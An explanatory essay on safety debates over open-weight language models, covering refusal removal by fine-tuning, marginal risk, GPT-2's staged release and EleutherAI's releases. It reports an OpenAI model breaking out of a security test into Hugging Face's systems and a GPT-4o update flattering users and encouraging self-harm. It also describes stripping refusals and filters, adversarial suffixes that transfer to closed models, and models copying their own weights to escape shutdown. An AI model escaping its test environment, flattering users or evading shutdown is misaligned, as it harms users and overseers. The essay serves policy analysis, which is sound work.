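# Safety researchers' concerns about openly released language models

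## What publishing a model's weights means, and what worries safety researchers

A language model consists mostly of numbers, called weights, which a computer uses to turn input text into output text. Some developers release open-weight models, posting the weights online for anyone to download, run and alter. Others keep the weights private and sell access to the model only through their own service or a partner's, in which case the model is called closed. Since 2019, researchers who fear catastrophic harm from AI have argued over open-weight releases. Some think these releases help malicious users and speed up a race between developers, while others think they give safety researchers the access they need.

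As of December 2026, the best open-weight models are Chinese and a few months behind the best closed models. Raschka (2026) estimates in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that the leading open-weight model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, is about three months behind, and that the strongest American one, Amazon's Ergo, is about six months behind.

### Weights, base models and refusals

Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* compares weights to billions or trillions of numerical dials, which an algorithm adjusts during training. Each one sets the strength of a connection between two nodes in a network. The file has no passages of text, so nobody can open it and delete one about poisons. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that knowledge is hard to remove once a model has absorbed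 it.

Most of that knowledge comes from pretraining, in which the developer feeds the model a vast body of text and adjusts the weights so that it gets better at predicting what comes next. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence for policymakers, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The result is a base model, which may respond to a question with an answer or with more questions, since both are plausible continuations of the text. The developer has not yet trained it to decline any requests. Developers sometimes publish base models. For example, Arcee AI's *Trinity-Large-TrueBase*, with 398 billion weights, comes "without any pre-baked alignment" and is meant for research and for others to build on.

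Fine-tuning is further training on a much smaller set of chosen examples. Some of it teaches the model to follow instructions and hold a conversation. Safety fine-tuning teaches it to refuse harmful requests and behave as its developer intends. In a common method, people rate the model's answers, and training adjusts the weights to make highly rated kinds of answers more likely.

A model's refusals are stored in the same weights as everything else it has learned, so a person who downloads a released model can train them away, as an experiment with Meta's Llama 2 showed in 2023. This costs little compared with pretraining, which the developer has already paid for.

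Running a model is harder than downloading it. The weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro take up about 5.6 terabytes, or 1.4 terabytes compressed, according to 问舟 (2026, *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*). That is too much for an ordinary home computer, but not for a rented cluster in a data centre.

People often call open-weight models "open source", which usually overstates what the developer has shared. A fully open-source release also includes the training data and code, under a licence that lets users do what they like. Llama 2 came without its training data, and its licence excluded companies with more than 700 million monthly users and forbade anyone to train other language models on its output. The distinction matters for transparency, since outsiders cannot rebuild or fully inspect a model without seeing its training data. It matters much less for misuse, because a competent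 programmer can write the code that runs the weights, and a licence does not deter someone planning a crime. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that Meta's models were used in Chinese military work despite an explicit ban in the licence.

### What a developer can still do after release

| | Closed model | Downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering requests | The developer screens what goes in and what comes out | Users decide whether to run a filter at all |
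| Watching for misuse | The developer can log use and look for signs of abuse | The developer sees nothing of what happens on other people's machines |
| Cutting off a user | The developer can check who its customers are and close accounts | There is no account to close |
| Correcting or recalling the model | One update reaches everybody, and the developer can withdraw the model | The developer can publish a better version, but the old copies still work |

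Two OpenAI releases from 2025 illustrate the last row. In April the company updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. In August it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month, by Casper and colleagues' count. If that model had shown a similar fault, OpenAI could have issued a repaired version and asked people to switch.

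Filters are even easier to lose than refusals, because they are separate software wrapped around the model. For the image generator Stable Diffusion, deleting a single line of code was enough, according to Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*. (They use "open-source" for any model with public architecture and weights, so their arguments apply to open-weight models.)

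The table slightly overstates the difference between closed and open models. Users still get forbidden answers from closed models with cleverly worded requests, known as jailbreaks, and some developers let customers fine-tune closed models, which gives a determined customer another way to get around refusals. Many people use open-weight models through hosting companies, which know what they are running and could watch for abuse. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing weights, can also take a file down, which stops casual users but not anyone who already has a copy.

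### How publication could lead to catastrophe

Safety researchers worry about misuse. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, someone can run the model without filters and train away its refusals. The model could then help that person do something they could not have managed alone, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into the controls of a power grid.

The middle step takes some skill. Seger and colleagues think a graduate-level course in machine learning is enough for fine-tuning, while teaching a model a new dangerous ability also requires suitable data and computing power. But one capable person can do the work and share the result, and Casper and colleagues report that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable safeguards. Some models have few safeguards to remove. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability.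 On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, refused none of the offensive-hacking and dual-use biology tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI set for it.

Most of the disagreement is about the final step, from a helpful answer to an actual catastrophe. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) cited two studies in which language models gave would-be attackers no significant advantage over the internet in finding what they needed for a biological attack. They added that information may not be the main obstacle. That was a fair reading in early 2024, but it is now dated. In 2025 several developers put stronger safeguards on new models because they could not rule out that the models had crossed the danger thresholds the developers had set. Those safeguards rely heavily on filters and monitoring, which a developer cannot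 enforce once the weights are published.

Published weights can also help people bypass the safeguards of closed models. Researchers used the weights of Llama 2 and another open model, Vicuna, to compute strings of characters that made a model obey harmful requests when added to the end of the request. The strings also worked on GPT-4, Bard and Claude, whose weights the researchers did not have.

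**Acceleration.** When a developer publishes weights, often with an account of how it trained them, rivals build on both instead of starting from nothing, and the leading companies hurry to stay ahead. More capable AI then arrives sooner, which leaves less time to learn how to make it safe and to write rules for it.

It seems uncertain whether publishing a model's weights helps rivals advance faster. Seger and colleagues expected advances at the frontier to come almost entirely from the leading laboratories, because few others have the chips, data and staff. They also noted that those laboratories can use what outsiders discover by working with open models, so publication might speed up the leaders as well as the followers. They did not try to measure the size of either effect.

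Loss of control is a danger that comes from the model itself and needs no malicious user. A future model might pursue aims its developer never intended, and be capable enough to earn money, rent computers and copy itself. The developer of a closed model has at least a chance of noticing this and shutting the model down. If the weights are public, copies run on machines that nobody has a list of, and no single party can switch them all off.

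Seger and colleagues mention abilities of this kind, including a model secretly copying its own weights elsewhere, and call them more speculative than the other dangers they discuss. Kapoor and colleagues leave takeover scenarios out of their analysis. How far a model can act on its own depends partly on the software around it, which may let it run code or open files. Hanna Foerster, a computer scientist at Cambridge, told Hall in *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety* that much of the danger comes from this software. This both eases and adds to the worry about open weights, because the weights do nothing until someone runs them, but whoever downloads them also decides what the model can access.

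### The case for release

Some safety research is impossible without weights. Interpretability researchers, who try to work out what the computations inside a model are doing, have to change values inside it and observe the effects. Other scientists need the models they study to remain available from year to year, and companies regularly retire closed models. After the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of its R1 model in January 2025, outside researchers could do safety work on a model close to the best of the day.

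Seger and colleagues accept much of this argument but think it is weaker than its advocates hope. Researchers can often test how a model behaves just by sending it requests, and many academics lack the computers to run the largest models even when the weights are free. Developers could instead give vetted researchers deeper access to closed models. Seger and colleagues acknowledge that developers would then choose their own examiners and, in effect, what those examiners may study. An outside body could grant access instead, but someone would have to set it up.

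Defenders also have reasons to want open weights. In the summer of 2026 an experimental OpenAI model broke out of a cybersecurity test and got into Hugging Face's systems. Hall reports that when Hugging Face investigated, the commercial American models it tried first refused to analyse some of the malicious code, so it turned to a Chinese open-weight model. Refusals that stop attackers can also stop people responding to an attack, since both may send the same code and ask how it works. Hospitals and banks have a more everyday reason to want weights, since running a model on their own machines lets them keep confidential records in the building.

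Another argument for open weights is that they distribute power. The developer of a closed model alone decides what it will and will not say to everyone who uses it, and Kapoor and colleagues count spreading that decision among the main benefits of openness. Ion Stoica of the University of California, Berkeley, objects to leaving the most powerful systems with a few companies, and doubts that restricting American developers would keep comparable models from malicious people elsewhere. Open weights probably spread control over how people use AI more than control over who builds it, because releasing them doesn't redistribute chips or money, and the original developer can use other people's improvements in its own products.

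The Decoder, reporting on tests by Britain's AI Security Institute, says one attraction of open-weight models is that no provider can change them or shut them down. This is useful to a business that depends on a model, but it also leads safety researchers to fear losing control, because they might be unable to stop one.

### Marginal risk

Much of the dispute is about what to compare a release with. Marginal risk is the harm that a release adds beyond what existing models, search engines and books already make possible. If, to use invented figures, the chance of a serious AI-assisted attack in a given year is 1.0 per cent now and would be 1.2 per cent if a new model's weights were published, the marginal risk of publishing is 0.2 percentage points. If the developer would otherwise have offered the model as a closed service, and jailbreaks of that service would have raised the chance to 1.1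 per cent, publishing the weights adds only 0.1 points. If an equally capable open-weight model is already available, another may add almost nothing.

Kapoor and colleagues turned the idea into a procedure. An analyst names the threat and the people behind it, describes the existing risk and defences, looks for evidence that open models add to the risk, asks how easily new defences could respond, and states the assumptions. They found six of seven earlier misuse studies incomplete by this standard. Their own preliminary results differed by type of harm. The marginal risk was already considerable for fake sexual images of real people, since anyone could adapt an open image model to a particular victim and run it on a laptop. They judged it low for automated searches for software flaws, assuming that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that the balance between attack and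 defence would not shift dramatically.

That assumption now looks weaker. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 finding that GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also raises the problem that small increases in risk can add up across releases. Suppose ten developers publish models in turn, and each release raises the yearly chance of an attack by 0.2 percentage points. The chance would rise from 1 per cent to 3 per cent, though each developer could truthfully say that its own model made little difference.

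## The staged release of GPT-2 in 2019

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI, then a little-known research laboratory, announced a language model called GPT-2 but declined to publish its 1.5 billion parameters, or weights. OpenAI had trained it on 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. It was a base model that had not been trained to refuse requests, so there was no such training for users to undo. The dispute over its release was about whether the public should have a model that wrote this well.

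GPT-2 did not write very well by today's standards. According to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), it produced reasonable samples about half the time on subjects that the web covers heavily, such as Brexit or Miley Cyrus, and could do poorly on technical ones. It sometimes described fires burning under water. But it could stay coherent for a page or more, and a version that OpenAI had fine-tuned on Amazon reviews could write a review to match a chosen star rating. OpenAI listed four malicious uses it could imagine, and neither biological weapons nor loss of control was among them. The four were misleading news articles, impersonation, fake or abusive social media posts, and spam or phishing.

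OpenAI also had later models in mind. It called its decision an experiment, said it was not sure the decision was right, and predicted that AI researchers would eventually need norms about what to publish, as biologists and computer security researchers already did. The argument from precedent is that if researchers get used to holding back models that may turn out to be harmless, they will already have the habit when someone builds a dangerous one. OpenAI knew that others could rebuild GPT-2, but it hoped that fewer would do so at first and that the field would use the time for discussion.

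### The reaction

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group fast.ai, reported in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019) that many academics who worked on language thought the model was nothing special and that OpenAI had kept it secret only to make it sound special. Howard agreed that GPT-2 was mainly a larger version of a model the same team had published months earlier, but he thought the academics were missing the point, because showing that something can be done is often the hardest step in developing a technology.

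Howard also estimated what a copy would cost. GPT-2 had about ten times as many parameters as its predecessor, which had taken eight graphics processors a month to train. Eighty rented processors could therefore do the job in a month for about $50,000, or perhaps twice that after some trial and error. Someone willing to wait ten months could do it with eight purchased processors for about $20,000. Howard pointed out that a foreign government trying to swing an election could easily afford this, while many of the people who might detect or answer its propaganda could not. But he also valued the couple of months of warning before a copy appeared, and he ended up undecided.

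The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, took no position on whether OpenAI should have withheld the full model, but objected to how it had done so. A few journalists had used the full model while academics had no access, and one of the headlines that followed was "Brace for the robot apocalypse." OpenAI had published a bulleted list of risks without properly assessing any of them, and outsiders could not do so themselves. EFF also disliked OpenAI's phrase "responsible disclosure", which in computer security means telling a software maker about a flaw and publishing the details once it is fixed. With GPT-2, no software maker could fix people's willingness to believe fake news, and OpenAI had set no date for publishing. EFF worried that other large companies would take the decision as permission to keep their own research private.

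Eric Zelikman, a Stanford student, defended OpenAI in *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, published in The Gradient. He was most concerned about astroturfing, or faking grassroots support. During the American fight over net neutrality, fake comments to the communications regulator were recognizable by their nearly identical wording. GPT-2 could have written each one differently. Zelikman conceded that governments and big companies could build their own version, and he expected a copy online within months whatever OpenAI did. He acknowledged that his case therefore depended heavily on precedent, and argued that it was better to debate norms over a model with limited consequences than to wait for a worse one. He would have preferred a fixed-length delay if he had believed that lawmakers and researchers would use the time.

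### Four releases

In February, OpenAI promised only that it would discuss its strategy again after six months. It introduced the term "staged release" in a May update, which MIT Technology Review described as a revision of the company's stance. OpenAI published the model in four sizes over nine months.

| 2019 | Parameters | What OpenAI provided alongside |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | A technical paper and code for generating text |
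| May | 355 million | Samples of text from all four sizes, and private access to the larger models for selected partners |
| August | 774 million | A report on the release so far, and a template contract for sharing unpublished models |
| November | 1.5 billion | A program for detecting GPT-2's text |

(OpenAI's earlier posts give the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million, but the models are the same.)

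Publishing the smaller models let OpenAI see how people used them, while the partners could study the largest one, whose dangers might not show up in a model a twelfth of its size. Before each step, OpenAI also considered other factors, including how soon others were likely to publish something similar. In May it judged that many groups could already train a model as capable as the 355-million-parameter version, so keeping it private would achieve little.

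Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain at Cornell University tested whether people found GPT-2's news articles credible. In results OpenAI reported in August, 72 per cent of one group did, compared with 83 per cent for real articles from the New York Times. A person had generated the samples and periodically selected some to show readers, as a disinformation team might, so the result does not show how credible unselected output would be. In a later Cornell survey, people rated the credibility of the 355-million-parameter model's text at an average of 6.07 out of 10, the 774-million model's at 6.72, and the full model's at 6.91. OpenAI said in November that the small last increase made it more inclined to release the full model.

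This is a marginal risk argument, made several years before Kapoor and colleagues set out their procedure. Its weak point is the baseline, because OpenAI compared the full model with one it had published in August. The increase was 0.19 points over the August model but 0.84 over the May model. The survey also could not show how much a propagandist would gain from GPT-2, since people can find an article credible without changing their minds, and propagandists could already hire writers.

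Researchers at the Middlebury Institute's centre on terrorism and extremism fine-tuned versions of GPT-2 on four ideologies: white supremacy, jihadist Islamism, Marxism and anarchism. The resulting models generated propaganda for each. This showed that an extremist group with some technical skill could do the same, but not that any group wanted to or that its recruiters needed more text.

OpenAI built a detector by fine-tuning another language model, RoBERTa, to distinguish GPT-2's output from the web pages in GPT-2's training data. It detected about 95 per cent of the full model's text. OpenAI thought this was too low to rely on alone, and had said in August that a working system would probably need at least 99.9 per cent accuracy.

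When few posts are machine-written, even an accurate detector can wrongly flag many posts by real people. Suppose 10,000 of a website's million posts are machine-written, and a detector is right 95 per cent of the time on both human and machine-written posts. It correctly flags 9,500 machine-written posts but also flags 49,500 by real people, so about five in six flagged posts are false positives. At 99.9 per cent accuracy, it correctly flags 9,990 and wrongly flags 990. OpenAI also found that text from larger or fine-tuned models was harder to detect. The Middlebury researchers had low accuracy in detecting their synthetic propaganda too, though they thought detectors could still give an expert reasonable grounds for suspicion.

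OpenAI monitored online forums for signs of misuse and found people discussing whether GPT-2 could help with spam and phishing. It found no sign that they had used the model this way or written code or instructions for doing so. In November it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far" and published the full model. It acknowledged that it could not know about every threat, which is a serious limitation because a government running a covert influence campaign has no reason to discuss its tools on a forum.

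### Connor Leahy's copy

The first serious challenge to the policy came from a student. On 6 June 2019 Leahy (2019) announced that he had trained his own 1.5-billion-parameter copy of GPT-2 and planned to publish it on 1 July. He had spent about 200 hours and €600 to €800 of his own money on the project. The cost was this low mostly because Google lent him a large cluster of its AI chips through a free programme for researchers. He thought that wide access to such models would push people to deal with online misinformation sooner, and he asked anyone who disagreed to persuade him otherwise.

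Jack Clark, Alec Radford and Jeff Wu of OpenAI talked to Leahy for an hour. He came away with a better opinion of the company but still intended to publish the weights. Then he talked to Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI. Shlegeris argued that publishing would set a bad precedent. He said someone would eventually build something truly dangerous, and by then researchers needed to be used to waiting when a colleague raised a safety concern. If people published over one another's objections, everyone would learn to hurry. On 13 June Leahy announced that he would not release the weights, though he still stood by most of what he had said about GPT-2.

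By then Leahy also knew that his copy of GPT-2 was poor. His *Addendum* (2019) gives its perplexity on three standard tests of text prediction. Perplexity measures roughly how many words a model is choosing between at each step, so lower is better. GPT-2 scored 18.67, 8.63 and 36.51, while Leahy's model scored 43.79, 109.47 and 202.29. He thought his model was probably less dangerous than even the smallest version OpenAI had published. He saw some risk in releasing it, because he believed its faults were easy to fix and someone could use it as a head start on a better model. But he called his decision not to release it mostly symbolic, a way of showing good faith before someone else succeeded in replicating GPT-2.

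People on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, disagreed about the value of Leahy's decision. The person who started the discussion was delighted. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had described a problem called the unilateralist's curse, in which many people can each take a risky step alone, so whoever most underestimates the danger takes it. Leahy could have acted alone, but he asked for objections, read them and changed his plan, even though he still thought OpenAI was wrong about this particular model.

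One commenter argued that there was no real danger to avert, so the gesture was purely symbolic, and that holding back a failed model let Leahy feel part of history. The commenter also asked whether it was good for only well-funded organisations to have the best models. The criticism of Leahy's motives seems weak, because he wrote that learning of the failure had, if anything, tempted him to publish and apologise.

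Another commenter thought it would have been cooperative for Leahy to email OpenAI privately before issuing a public ultimatum. The first poster replied that the talk with OpenAI had not changed Leahy's mind, and that Shlegeris would never have contacted him without the public post. The critic accepted this but said Leahy could not have known it in advance. Both wanted the norm, but they disagreed about whether someone who starts by publicly threatening to break it deserves much credit for stopping.

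Leahy's decision was a weak test of the norm, because he gave up very little by keeping a bad model private. Other developers' behaviour is better evidence. By August OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and none had published a full-size model. Hugging Face and the developers of Grover, a similar model, had adopted staged releases of their own. This restraint lasted about half a year. By November others had published larger models than GPT-2, as OpenAI acknowledged when it released the full-size GPT-2. Leahy later co-founded EleutherAI, which published its own language models and called limiting access to such models "a misguided attempt at security".

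### Did the delay work?

OpenAI's finding of little misuse does not by itself show whether the delay was effective or GPT-2 posed little danger. The delay may have given people time to prepare for a dangerous model, or the model may have been too weak to be worth a propagandist's trouble. Skilled groups may also have used it without anyone noticing.

What happened after November 2019 is more informative. If the delay had been preventing serious harm, that harm should have appeared once the full model was public, unless good defences had been developed during the nine months. It is hard to name any, and the detector fell well short of OpenAI's own standard. In *Import AI 375*, Clark (2024), who had helped to write the announcement, concluded that every misuse it listed did eventually happen, but mostly with much better systems that came out far later, and with less effect than he had expected.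 This is one participant's judgement and not a count of incidents, but he had reason to defend the delay, and his account suggests that the danger from GPT-2 was small.

Clark thinks he and his colleagues went wrong by imagining what an "evil OpenAI" would do with the model. Few malicious groups had that much skill. Misuse spread when companies built simple interfaces that anyone could use, which GPT-2's bare weights lacked. He also accepts much of EFF's complaint. OpenAI had compared synthetic news with real news, but it had run no experiment to support, for example, its claim about impersonation, and this made its fears harder to trust.

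He also suspects that the delay backfired by provoking people to copy GPT-2 just to prove OpenAI wrong. This can't be tested, and Grover, one of his examples, is an awkward one because its makers also withheld their largest versions at first. His point about cost is more solid. He takes a public estimate that GPT-2 cost about $50,000 to train in 2019 and calculates that the same job cost about $250 by 2024, so even a perfectly observed norm could not have kept such a model scarce for long.

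The argument from precedent depended on other developers following OpenAI's example, not on GPT-2 being dangerous, so none of this refutes it. Other developers did so only in part. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, ranks release methods from fully closed to fully open, and places staged release between fully closed models and models that outsiders can use through a developer's servers. Solaiman reviewed releases from 2018 to 2022 and found that closed or limited access to language models became more common after GPT-2, especially for powerful models from large companies. EFF had feared something close to this, although commercial motives could explain the trend just as well as OpenAI's example could. Shevlane's *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, an Oxford thesis based on 42 interviews with AI researchers, found some minor successes in changing how the field shared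 its work, but progress was slow overall, and researchers who expected prompt publication resisted.

Later attempts at staged release were usually shorter. In 2022 Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion through a hosted service and planned to release the weights afterwards, but someone leaked them after 12 days. In 2026 the developer of GLM-5.3 delayed releasing the model's weights by two weeks. GPT-2's nine-month staged release gave outside researchers enough time to design studies, run them and report back before the last release. Solaiman notes that substantial research on a model's social effects takes at least weeks and sometimes years.

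## EleutherAI's models without safety training, 2020 to 2022

In mid-2020 OpenAI published a paper on GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters. This time it kept the weights private, selling access through an online service and giving Microsoft an exclusive licence, as VentureBeat reported. That July Connor Leahy, who had tried to copy GPT-2 a year earlier, set up a server on the chat platform Discord with Sid Black and Leo Gao for people who wanted to reproduce GPT-3 and release it for free. They called the group EleutherAI, after the ancient Greek word for liberty.

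Anyone could join EleutherAI, and nobody drew a salary. Phang, Bradley and colleagues (2022) recall in *EleutherAI* that most early members were software engineers, hobbyists and researchers from other fields. Many of them worried about catastrophe from advanced AI, which was unusual for people who wanted to publish model weights. They hoped to help with alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, and thought publishing a large model was a good way to help.

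EleutherAI first assembled the Pile, a training set of more than 800 gigabytes of text from 22 sources, and published it on January 1, 2021. The next day it announced that CoreWeave, a cloud computing company, would lend it graphics processors free of charge. In return, EleutherAI would publish the weights it trained on them, giving CoreWeave a model like GPT-3 to offer its customers.

| Model | Weights published | Parameters | Compared with GPT-3 |
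|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo | March 2021 | 1.3 and 2.7 billion | Much smaller, and intended as practice |
| GPT-J-6B | June 2021 | 6 billion | About as good as a 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | February 2022 | 20 billion | Between the two largest versions on language tests |

All three were base models that had not been trained to refuse requests, so users had no refusal training to remove. When released, each was the largest English model of its type that the public could download. EleutherAI had left GPT-Neo on its hard drives for months, and wrote that it "really didn't think people would care" about models that small (EleutherAI, 2021).

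EleutherAI never reached its original target of a model the size of GPT-3, which in early 2021 it hoped to publish as soon as August. GPT-NeoX-20B came out six months after that date and was about a ninth of the size, partly because of a worldwide shortage of chips.

### Three arguments for release

In its 2021 post *Why Release a Large Language Model?*, EleutherAI first argued that releasing one would help safety research. It thought that the first AI powerful enough to transform society might be much like GPT-3, only larger. If so, researchers could learn about the dangers from existing models before anyone built a dangerous one. Interpretability researchers need a model's weights, and some abilities appear only in larger models, such as few-shot learning, which is picking up a task from a handful of examples in the request. The group considered models of GPT-3's size safe enough to publish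 because GPT-3 already existed and had not taken over the world.

The last step of this argument is weaker than the rest, because OpenAI had kept GPT-3 behind its own service, where it could monitor users and cut them off. A year without major incidents on that service was decent evidence that a model of this size would not cause a catastrophe by itself, but poor evidence about what people would do with the weights once they could download them.

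EleutherAI said that it would hold back a model of unprecedented size, "say one quadrillion parameters", because nobody could know what it might do. That is about 5,700 times the size of GPT-3, and the group gave no rule for models in between. A limit based on size would also not cover a model that became more capable through better data or training methods. In practice the group was somewhat more careful than its rule required. Leahy said in 2022 that it had discovered two ways of making models more capable and at first kept both secret, though it later published one, chain-of-thought prompting, in which the user gets a model to write out its reasoning step by step.

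EleutherAI also argued that more than 99 per cent of the damage from GPT-3 "was done the moment the paper was published". The paper showed that making a simple design bigger made it much more capable, so anyone with enough money could do the same. OpenAI expected a lead of six months at best. EleutherAI guessed that the most dangerous 1 per cent of malicious users would do more than 99 per cent of the harm, and that these would be well-funded groups that nobody could stop from building their own models. In *GPT-NeoX-20B*, Black, Biderman and colleagues (2022) similarly thought that companies and governments that could afford to train such a model were much more likely to do large-scale harm with one than a random individual was.

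Both percentages are guesses, and the evidence behind them is mixed. EleutherAI named six large models from other developers to show that the ability to build them was spreading. Two of these, Nvidia's Megatron-LM and Microsoft's Turing-NLG, came out before the GPT-3 paper. That supports the claim that rich companies would have built such models anyway, but counts against the claim that the paper did nearly all the damage.

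The argument also works much better for governments than for individuals. EleutherAI wrote that if volunteers with donated computers could build a model like GPT-3, then "just about anyone can", but the volunteers did not build one. Training even the smaller GPT-NeoX-20B took 96 data-centre graphics processors about 76 days, on hardware that CoreWeave lent for free. A lone programmer in 2021 could do very little with the GPT-3 paper but could download GPT-J in an afternoon.

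EleutherAI's last argument was that keeping models secret does not provide security. It compared language models to Photoshop, which nobody needed to ban because people learned that photographs could be fake. In the group's view, society had to find defences against machine-written propaganda whatever happened to any one model, and researchers needed to study the models to develop those defences. Meanwhile, a company could charge for access to its model, claim to have made the world safer, and lose nothing by it. Leahy told VentureBeat that anyone who wanted to spread extremist views would find it cheaper and easier to hire a troll farm.

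The principle that hiding a flaw is a bad substitute for fixing it comes from computer security. It fits language models badly because, as EFF had argued about GPT-2, no software maker can issue a fix for gullibility. The operator of a paid service can also filter requests and close accounts, and these measures still work when everybody knows how the model was made. The comparison with troll farms is better because it is at least about what a release adds to the means people already have.

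### The objection from acceleration

Many people who shared EleutherAI's fears about advanced AI thought its models would bring that AI closer. The group partly conceded this in the February 2022 version of *GPT-NeoX-20B*, which said the release might speed up capabilities research and so "place further time pressure on solving the alignment problem". The April version by Black and colleagues still mentions the acceleration, but its discussion of the release omits the time pressure.

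EleutherAI expected the release to have little effect on capabilities research, because the organisations pushing hardest for more capable AI already had better models and so had little to learn from this one. The most useful lesson from large language models, that making them larger worked, was already well known by 2022. The group reasoned that nobody could stop capabilities research altogether, so work that helped alignment more than capabilities should reduce the overall risk. It added that this argument depended on the circumstances of this particular release.

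On LessWrong, Hobbhahn and Räuker described four stances that people worried about AI could take.

| Stance | Reasoning | More plausible if |
|---|---|---|
| No acceleration | Anything that brings powerful AI sooner is bad until the safety questions have answers | Alignment is very hard, or powerful AI is close |
| Accepting side effects | Safety researchers have to work with advanced models, and this sometimes speeds things up a little | Larger models make alignment easier, and safety researchers barely affect the overall pace |
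| Gaining control | Safety-minded groups should hold the best technology and decide who may use it | Other developers are reckless, and would become more careful to get access |
| Accelerating everything | AI will probably be good, so sooner is better | Alignment is solved, or will be in time |

They found none of the first three clearly better than the others, and thought that most safety-minded laboratories accepted side effects. EleutherAI's case for release also belongs there. That case is hard to combine with gaining control, because a group that publishes its weights can no longer decide who uses them.

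A member of EleutherAI replied in the comments that its models were far behind the best, so they added very little to capabilities, while alignment research that would carry over to more advanced AI might well require large language models. Another commenter agreed that the models helped safety research, but pointed out that researchers who don't care about safety could benefit from access too. The commenter asked at what point people should stop treating alignment research as a reason to open up closed models.

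EleutherAI's case for release contains a tension. The February paper says that researchers need models "as close to the cutting edge as possible", but also that the release is acceptable because the model trails well behind. A model that is more useful for studying the frontier will usually be more useful for catching up with it. The two claims were probably compatible in 2022, since GPT-NeoX-20B appeared some 20 months after the GPT-3 paper and was still weaker on most language tests. They are much harder to reconcile in 2026, when the best open-weight model is about three months behind the frontier.

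The group's dataset, the Pile, may have helped other developers more than its model weights did. Black and colleagues note in a footnote that the makers of Jurassic-1, a commercial model larger than any of EleutherAI's, confirmed training it on the Pile. Working in public also carried risks. Phang and colleagues say that the group thought seriously about its major releases but could not check every conversation on an open server for potentially dangerous ideas.

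### An estimate in units of one GPT-3 paper

In 2022 an interviewer who had talked to Leahy for three hours tried to estimate the effects of EleutherAI's models numerically, in the comments under the published interview. A score of −1 means as much harm as publishing the GPT-3 paper did. Each estimate is a range meant to have an 80 per cent chance of containing the true value.

| Effect of EleutherAI | Low | High |
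|---|---|---|
| Publishing the Pile | −0.4 | −0.1 |
| Getting researchers interested in larger models | −0.1 | −0.025 |
| Models it might publish later | −1 | −0.1 |
| Publishing GPT-J | −0.4 | +0.2 |
| **Data, models and scaling** | **−1.9** | **−0.025** |
| Getting machine learning researchers interested in alignment | +0.2 | +1 |
| Four of five core members moving into alignment work | +0.25 | +1 |
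| Getting alignment researchers interested in methods for current kinds of model | +0.1 | +0.5 |
| Creating a place where both groups talked | +0.35 | +0.8 |
| **People** | **+0.9** | **+3.3** |
| **Total** | **−1** | **+3.275** |

The interviewer concluded that EleutherAI was plausibly good on balance. The interviewer did not calculate subtotals, but the effects related to data, models and scaling add up to a negative number even at the most favourable estimates. The positive total comes entirely from people starting to work on alignment or changing how they worked on it.

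Adding up the ends of the ranges is also unsound, as the interviewer partly acknowledged. A total of −1 requires all eight effects to land at their low ends together, which is very unlikely if they are independent, because some will turn out better than expected and others worse. If each range is treated as a bell curve, the correct method is to square the half-widths, add the squares and take the square root. This gives a combined half-width of 0.84, compared with 2.14 from simple addition. The midpoint stays at 1.14, so the 80 per cent range becomes roughly +0.3 to +2.0.

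The corrected range is better for EleutherAI than the original because all of it is above zero. But the effects are probably not independent, and some overlap. For example, a researcher who became interested in alignment by talking to people on the server could be counted twice. Dropping the entry for creating a place to talk avoids this but moves the range to about −0.2 to +1.4, so removing one doubtful entry makes net harm possible again. The unit is also uncertain, because nobody has measured how much harm the GPT-3 paper did.

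The estimate also fits badly with EleutherAI's argument. If the paper caused 99 per cent of the harm, everything that followed caused only about a hundredth of a unit. The interviewer was sympathetic but still thought that GPT-J alone might have done 0.4 units of harm.

The estimate is some evidence that the community did good, but very little evidence about whether publishing GPT-J did. The group could have introduced programmers to alignment through a Discord server without publishing any weights. On the other hand, people came because the group was building something they could use, and Leahy said that several professors had arrived out of interest in large models and left thinking that alignment mattered.

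In the same defence, the interviewer had also asked what choice the founders had once the project was under way, and whether they should have told people who had worked for months that they could not publish after all. Another commenter thought this described a common way for people to end up contributing to catastrophic risks. Leahy had faced the same choice over his GPT-2 copy and decided not to release it, but he was working alone then and the model was bad.

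### GPT-4chan and WormGPT

The two best-known cases of misuse involve GPT-J. In June 2022 Yannic Kilcher, who makes videos about AI research, announced that he had fine-tuned it on 3.3 million threads from 4chan's Politically Incorrect board, where many users post racist and antisemitic abuse. He called the result GPT-4chan and set nine copies to post on the board as if they were people. They wrote about 15,000 posts in a day, more than a tenth of the board's traffic, according to Vice's *AI Trained on 4Chan Becomes ‘Hate Speech Machine’* (2022). The total passed 30,000 over several days.

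Kilcher also put the weights on Hugging Face, which first added warnings, then limited access, and finally blocked downloads. By then, people had downloaded the model more than 1,400 times, and several had posted copies elsewhere (The Gradient, 2022).

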